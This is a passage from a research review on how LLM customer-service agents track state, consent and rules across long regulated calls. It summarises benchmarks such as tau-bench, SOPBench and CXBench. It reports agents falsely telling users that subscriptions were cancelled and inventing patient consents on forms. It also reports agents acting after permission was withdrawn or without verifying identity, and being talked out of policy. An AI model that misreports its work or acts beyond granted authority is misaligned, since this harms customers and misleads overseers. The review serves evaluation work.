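The second problem has the same structure as Ruiz's remark about her lawyer, which bars discussion of the card debt but not the medical bill. A model that treated the restriction as these models treat the pill would stop discussing both debts. Both models are old, and the larger one did better on all three problems, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The problems would be easy to rewrite with debts and consents in place of pills and boxes.

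### Writing the state down

A model can get around the limit on layers by writing out the current state after each update. The next step then starts from that text and has to apply only one change, so the number of layers no longer has to grow with the length of the conversation. Tang and colleagues cite several theoretical papers that reach this conclusion. A record kept outside the model has the same effect, and it remains available when the conversation no longer fits in the context window.

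Whether a written record of the conversation's state helps depends on what produces it. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested open models on MultiWOZ and a similar collection, with the model searching a database for the customer. Without help, five of the models produced exactly the right search 31.8 percent of the time. Having them write out the full state first raised this to only 35.3 percent, or 39.3 percent with ten examples in the prompt. It also made them get about half of the searches wrong that they would have got right without it. A small tracker trained for the purpose reached 54.9 percent.

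The best method scored 62.1 percent and left most of the model's search unchanged. A small classifier used the model's internal values to identify which slots were active, and ordinary code filled in any missing value from the customer's most recent words.

Dokme and Heck also measured what happens to an old value after a customer changes it. Across eight models, both values stayed readable at the places where the customer had mentioned them. Both also continued to affect what the model did, although hiding the old value from the model had less than half as much effect once the customer had replaced it. Four turns after the change, four of the models depended more on the original mention of the old value than on that of the new one. The other four showed no clear difference.

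The old value directly caused some of the mistakes. The researchers took 28 searches in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had used an outdated value, hid the old mention and reran them. This fixed 17 of the 28. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it fixed 47 of 121. Hiding unrelated text fixed about a tenth of the mistakes.

These corrections concerned things like hotels and restaurants, but they are the closest evidence here on what happens when a caller corrects his identity, as Robin Keller's husband did after the agent took him for Robin. If models handle both kinds of correction the same way, "verified as Robin" could keep affecting the agent's answers for several turns after he says who he is. A system could reduce that risk by removing the old conclusion from the model's input while keeping it in the log for later review.

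### Twelve updates at 98 percent

Even a small error rate adds up over a call. Suppose a call contains twelve updates and the agent has a 98 percent chance of recording each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all twelve right is

0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

so roughly one call in five contains at least one mistake. To get all twelve right in 95 percent of calls, the agent would need to be right about 99.6 percent of the time on each update.

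Errors in real calls probably aren't independent. A bad line or an unfamiliar accent can cause several mistakes in one call and none in the next. The same number of mistakes then falls on fewer calls, so more than 78 percent of calls are perfect. Suppose each update has a 98 percent chance of being right. If every mistake came in a call where all twelve updates went wrong, 98 percent of calls would be perfect. If no call contained more than one mistake, 24 percent of calls would contain one and 76 percent would be perfect. The true share lies between 76 and 98 percent, so the 78 percent expected under independence is close to the worst case.

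More seriously, the 98 percent rate may not apply to every update. One mistake can cause others. For example, an agent that wrongly treats the medical bill as the current topic will misunderstand "the other one". Models also tend to do worse when they receive a task in pieces over many turns. And the average can be high even when an agent handles one kind of update poorly. An agent that records 99.5 percent of ordinary facts but only 80 percent of withdrawals averages about 98 percent over eleven ordinary facts and one withdrawal.

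An agent can miss a change and still end up with the right record. If Ruiz changes her callback day twice, the agent only has to catch the second change. That helps with a callback that is days away, but not with a permission the agent used before it caught the last change.

### When someone withdraws permission

Several experiments from 2026 test withdrawals directly. The most detailed, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), places an assistant in a simulated office chat. A worker asks it to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Someone then cancels. Only the worker who asked, or a colleague that worker has named to decide, has the authority to cancel. In other versions, the cancellation comes from a colleague without that authority, a manager or a software bot, or a colleague reports that the worker has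 cancelled. In one version, the worker cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead anyway.

The researchers built 1,440 episodes and kept 1,080 for the final test. They ran six models with and without a paragraph of policy on who may cancel. Each cell below gives the rate without the policy, then the rate with it.

| Model | Acted after the worker's own direct cancellation | Dropped the task, without checking, after someone with no authority cancelled | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead" after the worker cancelled |
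|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69%, 75% | 18%, 13% | 94%, 89% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 39%, 47% | 19%, 5% | 100%, 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39%, 22% | 61%, 56% | 67%, 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0%, 0% | 64%, 21% | 72%, 11% |
| gpt-6-luna | 8%, 36% | 58%, 24% | 72%, 44% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0%, 0% | 28%, 1% | 8%, 0% |

The figures in the third column include some tasks that the models simply forgot. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 64 percent of tasks that nobody had cancelled, so its 61 percent in that column doesn't show that it was following anyone's instructions.

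The first two columns of results correspond to the two equations of the permission model. A model that acts after a valid cancellation has usually lost track of the cancellation, which is an error in U. For example, Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge the cancellation, then book the room a few turns later when the agenda was ready. A model that drops a task because of what a colleague said has registered the statement but wrongly treated it as authoritative, which is an error in R.

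The two errors have different remedies. When Wei and colleagues added a policy sentence explaining who can release a promise, the larger models made fewer errors of authority, but the smaller ones kept acting on cancelled tasks almost as often as before. Of the extra information the researchers tried, only a note that the promise had been released made models less likely to act on cancelled tasks. Having the agent keep a running list of promises eliminated this error in four of the five models tested. With both the list and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83 percent of episodes correctly, compared with 49 percent with the policy alone.

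Cancelling a room booking differs from withdrawing legal consent, but the risk shown in the last column applies to all the earlier calls. If Robin had told the hospital not to discuss her bill with her husband, and he came back on the line to say she had changed her mind, most of these models would probably have believed him. The written policy nearly solved this problem for the two strongest models but did little for the two weakest.

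In those episodes the agent could read the cancellation, but authority can also change outside the conversation, through the input eₜ. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models 18 tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, could change before the agent acted. The prompt stated the rule on authorization. When a notice arrived in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have shown them the change. So if Ruiz's lawyer writes to the collector while its agent is on the phone with her, the collector shouldn't rely on the agent to check. Its software should notify the agent of the letter or block the action.

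### Withdrawing only part of a permission

A change often affects only some of what a person agreed to. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each approval along with the facts it depends on. If a customer changes one passenger's travel date, the system cancels the approval for that passenger's flight and keeps the other passenger's. If the new flight costs more than the customer's limit, the system asks only about the price.

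One test compared the selective method with simpler ones on recorded actions, with a limit of four questions to the customer. Reusing old approvals completed 87.5 percent of the tasks, but only 25.0 percent safely. Cancelling every approval after any change was always safe but completed only 37.5 percent, because the agent used up its questions asking again about things the customer had already approved. The selective method completed 91.7 percent, all safely. This test used fixed rules and no language model, so it measures only how well each method tracks approvals. In a test with three language models on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks, the number of runs containing an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8.

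Without such records, a narrow consent can turn into a broad one. In an example from *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange care for patients, the agent got a patient's permission to contact the patient's primary care office. It later told a wheelchair clinic that the patient had also signed a consent for the clinic's evaluation. It had also confirmed on a form that the patient had reviewed how to revoke the authorization, although the agent had never raised the subject. All 16 runs of the task included a false statement on that form. *Always-On Agents* calls this spread of a permission from one purpose to another "privilege drift".

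### When the facts are right

A record can mislead an agent even if every entry in it is true and current. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live and version 8 is current, so a system that checks for a live approval and a current version separately will allow the change, even though no live approval covers it. The record has to link each consent to the facts it was given for. Otherwise, Robin's agreement to discuss the bill and her husband's presence on the line could together look like permission to discuss her neurology notes.

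The record can also differ from what the agent tells the customer. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), agents tried to cancel subscriptions with companies that put up obstacles such as surveys and discount offers. In 184 of the 440 episodes that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. One very small model made more than half of these false reports, but six others also made some.

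An agent can have the right facts and still fail to act on them, as Varshney and Yadav's model sometimes did. Dokme and Heck measured this problem by building each database search from the customer's true current state. The searches were exactly right 98.3 percent of the time, up from 31.8 percent, but the share of tasks the models completed rose only from 27.2 to 42.3 percent.

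## Experiments on keeping to rules in long conversations

Besides tracking the facts, an agent has to apply them, together with its instructions, at the right turn. Models do this worse when information arrives in pieces than all at once.

### One problem in five pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) made the best-known measurement of this effect in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, or shards, that a user reveals turn by turn. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The sharded version starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later shards mention his sister, his rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting.

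A model that answers before it is given the detail about melting will say three hours. But eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour, and the correct answer is five hours. To reach it, the model has to abandon an answer it has already given.

The researchers tested 15 models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, tool calls, table captions and document summaries, and solving arithmetic problems. A second model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The researchers did not tell the model under test that more details were coming.

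Each model received each instruction in three forms: whole, in shards sent turn by turn, and as a single message listing all the shards. Scores fell by 39 percent on average when the shards arrived turn by turn. The rewording explains little of this drop, because scores with the list averaged 95.1 percent of those with the original wording. GPT-4o solved 93.8 percent of the arithmetic problems when it was given them whole and 67.9 percent when it was given them in pieces. The scoring favoured the turn-by-turn conversations, because a model got credit for its best answer at any turn.

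### Ability and unreliability

An average score of 60 can describe two very different models. One solves six problems in ten every time and never solves the other four. The other solves every problem, but only on six attempts out of ten. To tell such cases apart, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and computed two numbers from the scores:

A = 90th percentile

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

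Aptitude (A) is how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability (U) is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Averaged over all the problems, A is 60 and U is 0 for the model that always solves the same six, while both are 100 for the erratic model.

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16 percent and raised unreliability by 112 percent. The gap between good and bad runs of the same split instruction averaged about 50 points. Making the model's word choice less random didn't fix this. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 on whole instructions and about 30 on split ones. A company that tests its agent on one simulated call therefore learns little about how the agent will handle the same call another time.

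Much of the trouble seems to start with an early guess. In the coding and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when a model guessed, so the problems that prompted early guesses may also have been harder. But the length of the answers supports this explanation. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew with each attempt and ended up much longer than those the models gave when they received the whole instruction at once. The models were apparently revising their first attempt when they should have started again.

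Splitting up a task doesn't always lower a model's scores. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about the same when they translated a document two sentences at a time, because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of an earlier one. A regulated call is closer to the snowball problem, because a statement like "I'm her brother" changes what the agent may say about everything it was about to discuss.

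### How much of the effect remains

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test on five models with 627 instructions. Splitting the instructions lowered scores on a 100-point scale by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Based on the averages in the original study, GPT-4o lost about 28 points there, so the two tests' results can't be compared directly. In the new test, Luna's loss was about 70 percent of GPT-4o's. Scores fell most on tool calls and database queries, and least on summaries.

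Two of the original researchers also co-wrote a follow-up, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026). It distinguishes three things a user can do partway through a conversation: reveal a new detail, revise an old one, or switch to a related task that reuses some of the details. Each happened twice in a conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks GPT 5.5 got right, and its last row combines all three changes.

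| What the user does | Arithmetic | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Reveals details later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switches task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Does all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

When details arrived late, GPT-4o's arithmetic score fell 26 points in the original study, while GPT 5.5's fell only three here, although these conversations were also shorter. Search is the exception. Switching lowers scores most in arithmetic and database queries. The software column covers only 50 tasks, so a difference of a few points there means little.

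Robin Keller's husband made this kind of switch when he changed the subject from her bill to her neurologist. Tack and colleagues found that models often lose track of what the user wants after such a switch. After each turn of the arithmetic conversations, they asked GPT 5.1 what the user now wanted. With two changes per conversation, it was right 98 percent of the time when the user revealed details, 96 percent when the user revised them, and 82 percent when the user switched tasks.

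*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the original design, which reveals shards in a shuffled order, can produce nonsense, such as a change to a variable that nobody has defined yet. Laban and colleagues had partly guarded against this by discarding any instruction if models given its shards as a shuffled list scored below 80 percent of their score on the original. The 2026 paper also excludes the caption and summary tasks, because models did badly on them even with the whole instruction.

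Evidence from real users supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on patients' actual questions and follow-ups. Every model, including GPT-5, scored lower after the first question, and Claude Haiku had lost 25 points by the third. But follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, and the study did not also ask the models the same questions in a single message for comparison.

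Models don't always perform much worse in long conversations than they do with a single message. In tests where models also looked up documents, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-message performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training models on their own single-message behaviour closes most of the gap.

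### The agent's own words

If a model's early guesses cause the damage, hiding them should raise its scores. Li and colleagues replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, but they rose by 22.3 points on tool calls and fell by 13.3 on code. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

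Some of those results would have changed on any rerun, so the researchers also replayed 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B unedited. Hiding the model's replies improved results by 35.8 points over the unedited replay. The 40 conversations were a selected group, so the size of the gain may differ in other conversations, but the model's own replies clearly contributed to its failures.

Hiding an agent's own turns from it would be risky in a regulated call, because the agent couldn't check whether it had given Ruiz the required disclosure.

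### Length of the text

As a conversation gets longer, the model has more text to search, often more rules to follow, and a longer gap between reading a rule and needing it. Most tests of long conversations change all three together, but some experiments come close to isolating one.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested how text length affects recall. He generated a book about 8,780 invented guilds, creatures and solar systems, so that models couldn't know the answers from training, then asked about facts in extracts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall stayed near perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and then fell sharply. Near their limits, the models mostly declined to answer. In 5,760 questions about facts the book didn't contain, they never invented an answer.

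A ten-minute phone call is perhaps 2,000 tokens, so the conversation alone won't reach those lengths, though tool results and a long policy might bring an agent closer. Length doesn't explain Laban and colleagues' results either, since most of their conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens.

Eliav's questions included the name of the thing they asked about, which makes a fact easier to find. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a harder test called NoLiMa, in which the question and the relevant fact share no important words. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models fell below half of their short-text accuracy, and GPT-4o dropped from 99.3 to 69.7 percent. Those models are old, but Ruiz's call presents the same problem, because a search for "inconvenient times" won't match "I work nights".

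### Number of rules

In 2025, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words. The best model included only 68 percent of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test on newer models and raised the number of words because 500 had become easy. GPT 5.5 included 99 percent of the words at almost every level up to 5,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro started to miss some at around 750.

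Eliav's results look far worse. He gave five models between 10 and 160 rules on things like length, required words and the exact opening of the answer. Once there were 80 rules, none of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced an answer that followed them all.

Much of the difference comes from what each test counts. Arize reports the share of rules that a model followed, while Eliav reports the share of answers with no violation. Small error rates add up over many rules, just as they do over many updates. If errors are independent, a model that follows each rule 99 percent of the time follows all 80 only 45 percent of the time, and one that follows each rule 95 percent of the time follows all 80 less than 2 percent of the time. The law is closer to Eliav's measure, since an agent that follows 79 rules but tells the brother about the debt has still made an unlawful disclosure.

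How well a model complies also depends on the kind of rule. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time. The model always obeyed a ban on commas and included required keywords 98 percent of the time, but it wrote the right number of sentences only 73 percent of the time. Inserting a word is among the easiest instructions for a model to follow, so Arize's limit of thousands probably doesn't apply to a collection policy.

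Kutomanov tried to measure the effect of the number of rules alone. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules were equally hard and did not interfere with each other. The model could follow about 37 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the figure fell to about 18 rules. Banks would not run an agent on this model today, but the same test on newer models would give figures to compare with these.

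### Distance between a rule and its use

The most useful experiment on distance is MMMT-IF, which Kutomanov also reviews. Models answered questions about images in conversations of up to 20 turns. Between questions, the user added a total of up to six rules about the form of the answers. Average compliance fell from 81 percent at the first turn to 64 percent at the twentieth.

That decline reflects all three causes, but when the researchers repeated every rule at the end of the input, compliance rose by 22.3 points, even though the number of rules was the same and the text was slightly longer. The models could follow many of the rules they had been breaking once they no longer had to find them in earlier turns.

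*SEQUOR* (2026) follows conversations for 50 turns and includes cases with a single rule, where the number of rules cannot explain a decline. In those cases, accuracy still fell by more than 11 percent between the first turn and the last, according to Kutomanov. It fell by more than 40 percent when the user introduced several rules over time. Replacing a rule midway brought accuracy back to its starting level, as we would expect if distance from the rule matters, but accuracy then declined faster than before.

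These rules came from the user during the conversation, but companies usually put their policies in the system prompt. Putting rules there doesn't reliably make models follow them. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving the rules between the system prompt and the user's message helped some models and hurt others. Kutomanov also describes AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 expert-written dialogues that include tests of system-prompt rules and of requirements carried over many turns. GPT-5's average pass rate across the three kinds of dialogue in AdvancedIF was 77.9 percent.

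### Rules that wait for a trigger

Most of the rules in these experiments are standing rules, which apply to every answer. Many of the rules in Regulation F are conditional: if the caller says that a lawyer represents her, stop discussing that debt. An agent that follows a standing rule leaves examples of it in the conversation, which probably helps it to continue. A conditional rule may go unused for twenty turns. The agent then has to notice the trigger, recall the rule and act on it:

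Pr(kept) = Pr(notices) × Pr(recalls, having noticed) × Pr(acts, having recalled)

If each of three steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the agent keeps the rule 86 percent of the time. A standing rule has no trigger, so the agent can't miss one or respond to a false one. By contrast, an agent that watches for mentions of a lawyer may stop a lawful conversation because Ruiz says her sister is a lawyer.

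*TriggerBench* (2026) tests this ability. The model learns of a constraint early on and should raise it unprompted when a later event, the trigger, makes it relevant. For instance, someone who has switched off a software safeguard for testing needs a reminder before release. Control conversations contain no trigger, so a model can't pass by warning every time. Models did notably worse when the trigger arrived together with another task. Ruiz could easily produce that combination by saying "My lawyer has the card one, but what do I owe on it?", which gives the agent a reason not to answer along with a direct question.

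Models also follow standing rules less reliably when they have a competing task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that compliance with formatting rules dropped by 2 to 21 percent when the model also had to solve a problem. Compliance fell most for rules about how an answer should end and hardly at all for prohibitions. That is mildly encouraging, since many legal rules are prohibitions, but a ban on discussing a debt depends on who is listening, unlike a formatting ban, which is the same in every conversation.

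Real instructions for agents contain many conditional rules. In AgentIF, a test that Kutomanov says draws on real agent applications, the best model fully followed fewer than 30 percent of the instructions. Those instructions were also long and full of tool descriptions, so the conditions may explain only part of the result. None of these experiments presents the same rule in both a standing and a conditional form, so how much the form affects whether models follow the rule remains unknown.

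### Repeating the rules

The MMMT-IF result suggests a simple remedy, repeating the rules just before the agent needs them. Laban and colleagues tried something similar with the user's requirements. In one version, the user repeated all earlier shards at every turn. In another, the user listed all the shards once at the end, after telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong. The scores are averages over four tasks.

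| Model | Whole instruction | Shards | Shards, all repeated each turn | Shards, one recap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

The final recap worked better, but on a live call the last turn isn't known in advance. Neither version removed the model's early answers from the conversation. A general warning barely helped. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask, raised its score from 59.1 to 60.2.

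Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a perfect summary of the user's current request at every turn. This raised accuracy on database queries with a change of task from 65 to 75 percent, still short of the 80 percent the model reached with a single message. The remaining errors can't come from losing track of the request, because the summary contained it.

The closest test of an agent with a written policy is in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025), which uses τ-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service. The researchers read through failed conversations and found that agents forgot the customer's first request, broke policy rules and picked the wrong tools. Their system, IRMA, rewrites the agent's input before each step. Ordinary code adds the customer's earlier messages, one model adds a checklist of the policy rules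 that seem relevant, and another suggests a few tools. IRMA also prompts the agent to ask questions before it acts.

With GPT-4o as the agent, IRMA completed 52.8 percent of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 51.4 percent for the same model using its tools in the standard way. Its score rose from 42.4 to 47.2 percent on airline tasks but fell from 60.5 to 58.3 percent on retail ones. Consistency improved more, with the share of tasks completed on all five attempts rising by 12.7 points. In Laban and colleagues' terms, IRMA made the agent more reliable without making it much more able. The study doesn't show how much of that came from the checklist, because IRMA introduced its other additions at the same time.

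IRMA needs up to two extra model calls for each customer message, and phone callers have to wait for them, although Mishra and colleagues found that conversations took fewer turns. Repeating the whole policy is simpler but adds text. If the software keeps every copy, a 2,000-token policy repeated at 30 turns adds up to 60,000 tokens, close to the range where Eliav's models began to lose facts. Keeping only the latest copy avoids this. Extra rules may also make a model worse at the task itself. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, adding formatting rules cut accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 93 to 27 percent.

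IRMA has a further weakness for regulated calls. The model that writes the checklist is instructed to return nothing when the customer is answering a question from the agent. This saves effort for an airline, but Ruiz's brother, like most callers, says who he is because the agent has asked. A collector that adapted IRMA would have to check the rules after answers too, and would still rely on a language model to detect that "I'm her brother" had changed the rules.

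## Service agents that reach the right result by the wrong procedure

IRMA's scores come from τ-bench, which grades an agent mainly by a final-state check, which uses only the company's records at the end of the conversation. If a collector graded its agents this way, one of them could tell Ruiz's brother about her debt, book the callback she wanted and pass, because the disclosure changed no record. A process check tests whether the required steps occurred in order. A run that passes the final-state check but fails the process check is a false-pass.

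### A simulated customer and a database

τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a written policy and tools that read or change a database. A simulated customer then contacts the agent with one of 115 retail or 50 airline problems. In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchanges, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent succeeds only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions 54.04 and 41.64 at some point.

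Ordinary code can check all of this, so nobody has to judge the conversation. But the policy also requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before it makes a return, and an agent that returns the bottle without asking leaves the database in the same state as one that asks first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass and still break the policy.

They also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that all k independent runs of the same task succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

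pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60 percent.

An agent with an 80 percent chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Real agents usually score higher than this formula gives, because their failures cluster on certain tasks. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 79 percent on single runs of the retail tasks and 58 percent on pass^4, whereas 0.79⁴ is about 39 percent.

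The successor, τ²-bench, appeared in June 2025. It adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, just as a caller to technical support has to change settings on their own phone. The best models score close to the maximum on some of these tasks. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* with 99.3 percent, and GPT-5.4 ranked third with 98.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 also ranked first on LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail*, with 91.9 percent.

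Airline scores are lower. GPT-5.1 led with 80.0 percent on November 20, 2026, according to OpenRouter, which runs the test to compare model hosts rather than models. Faulty tasks may account for some of the missing 20 points. Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released τ³-bench with task corrections, tests of voice agents and a new banking domain. The banking agent has to search 698 documents, including procedures for disputes and identity checks.

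### Testing whether an action was allowed yet

An agent can also reach the right final state by guessing. Suppose someone asks a motor vehicle office to book a driving test, and the rules require the person to be at least 16 and to have passed the knowledge test. An agent that books without checking either requirement will be right whenever the person meets both.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SOPBench*, designed a test that catches this. Each action that a customer can request has preconditions, and the agent has a tool for checking each one. The preconditions combine in four ways:

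- a single condition, such as valid insurance before renewing a vehicle's registration
- several conditions that must all hold, as for the driving test
- alternatives, such as a password or a Social Security number to prove identity
- a chain, in which the agent must check one condition before the next

The researchers then vary which conditions are true. When an action requires three conditions, they can be true or false in eight combinations, and the agent should act only when all three are true. The test therefore covers refusals as well as completed requests.

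A program with the same rules written in code runs alongside the agent. To pass, the agent must take no action whose preconditions are unmet, and it must leave the database in the same state as the program does. It must also make every required check before acting, so an agent that guesses correctly without checking fails. To test this, Li, Huang and colleagues draw the actions as a graph, with an arrow from each check to the action that depends on it, and compare the agent's tool calls with the graph.

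In the terms of the earlier model, the program can compute the permission state exactly because every relevant fact is in a database and every relevant step is a tool call. The revised version has 167 tools in seven domains and more than 900 test cases. Of the 18 models tested, reasoning models such as o4-mini-high did best, while other strong models of early 2025 passed 30 to 50 percent of cases. Customers could also easily talk agents into ignoring the rules.

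SOPBench would not catch the disclosure to Ruiz's brother, though. Spoken disclosures and missing notices do not appear in a graph of tool calls, so a grader has to read the conversation to find them.

### False-passes on τ-bench

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 read whole τ-bench conversations and grade them on six conditions. The agent had to follow the policy, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer direct questions. Its statements about the policy, the records and its own actions had to be accurate. The table shows the retail results for three models, first by τ-bench's own check and then counting only runs that also met all six conditions.

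| Model | Single run | Single run, no violation | pass^4 | pass^4, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |

Across both domains, between 27 and 78 percent of each model's successes contained a violation. Mistral-Large-3 does better than Kimi-K2-Thinking when judged only by the final state, but worse when violations are also counted. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline false passes by hand and confirmed about 94 percent of them. They also found that a few successes were accidental because the simulated customer confirmed a change and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act.

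*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) found violations in an even larger share of successes. Of 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83 percent) broke at least one rule in the agent's instructions. But in 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude conversations examined, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the benchmark forbids but a customer would hardly notice. Another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts seven times without verifying the customers' identities, which could be unlawful at a bank or a hospital. A single false-pass rate counts both kinds of violation equally.

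False-passes differ from what *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success, where an agent tells the customer that it has finished a task when it hasn't, like the agents that reported subscriptions as cancelled. A final-state check catches false success but misses false-passes.

### Rules with a legal source

τ-bench uses invented policies for a shop and an airline, while *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) takes its rules from regulations. The benchmark has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, health care, utilities and government benefits. Genesys, which sells software for contact centres, partly funded the work.

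The researchers extracted 55 obligations from published regulations and merged duplicates, which left 53. They wrote a rule card for each. A card cites the regulation and states when the obligation applies, what the agent must do, what evidence of this the trace should contain, and how to grade it. Language models then generated tasks from the cards, and software checked that each task was consistent, for example that the simulated customer knew every detail it would have to confirm.

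By default, the agent can't submit anything itself. It prepares a draft, the simulated customer confirms the details, and the benchmark's software files the draft if it matches what the customer confirmed. This guard protects only the final submission. The agent can still skip a notice or promise the customer a refund without the authority to do so.

After the conversation, one check compares the final records with what the customer wanted. The process check has two parts. Ordinary code handles fixed rules such as the order of steps, and an LLM judge handles rules about meaning, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise. The results combine as follows:

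process = fixed rules passed AND judge passed

success = outcome AND process

false-pass = outcome AND NOT process

If the judge finds any violation, however minor, the run fails the process check.

### One dispute, two conversations

Yu and colleagues illustrate the false-pass with Regulation E, the US rules on electronic payments. A bank may require a customer who reports an error orally to confirm it in writing, but it must say so and give the address when the customer makes the report (12 CFR 1005.11(b)(2)). The notice matters because if the bank doesn't receive the confirmation within ten business days, it need not credit the account while it continues to investigate.

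In one of the benchmark's tasks, a cash machine paid out $60 but debited the customer's account by $100. The bank requires written confirmation. Suppose two agents handle the task.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reports the error orally | Yes | Yes |
| The agent explains the written confirmation and gives the address | Yes | No |
| The agent drafts a dispute and asks the customer to check it | Yes | Yes |
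| The customer confirms and the software files the dispute | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome check | Pass | Pass |
| Process check, if nothing else went wrong | Pass | Fail |

The two filed disputes are identical, so inspecting the bank's records would not distinguish the agents. Agent B's customer may believe nothing more is needed, especially after confirming the draft. But that confirmation is CXBench's own safeguard and doesn't replace the written confirmation the bank requires.

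Regulation E requires the notice when the customer reports the error, but the CXBench benchmark accepts it at any point before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft. An agent that spent ten turns on other questions before giving the notice would pass the check but might still be too late under the regulation.

### Results for seven models

Each of seven models handled each task once, which gave 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 runs (69.3 percent), but only 116 (13.8 percent) passed both checks. The other 466 of the 582 were false-passes, or 55.5 percent of all runs and 80.1 percent of those with the right outcome.

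| Model | Right outcome | Passed both checks | False-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| qwen3.6-plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
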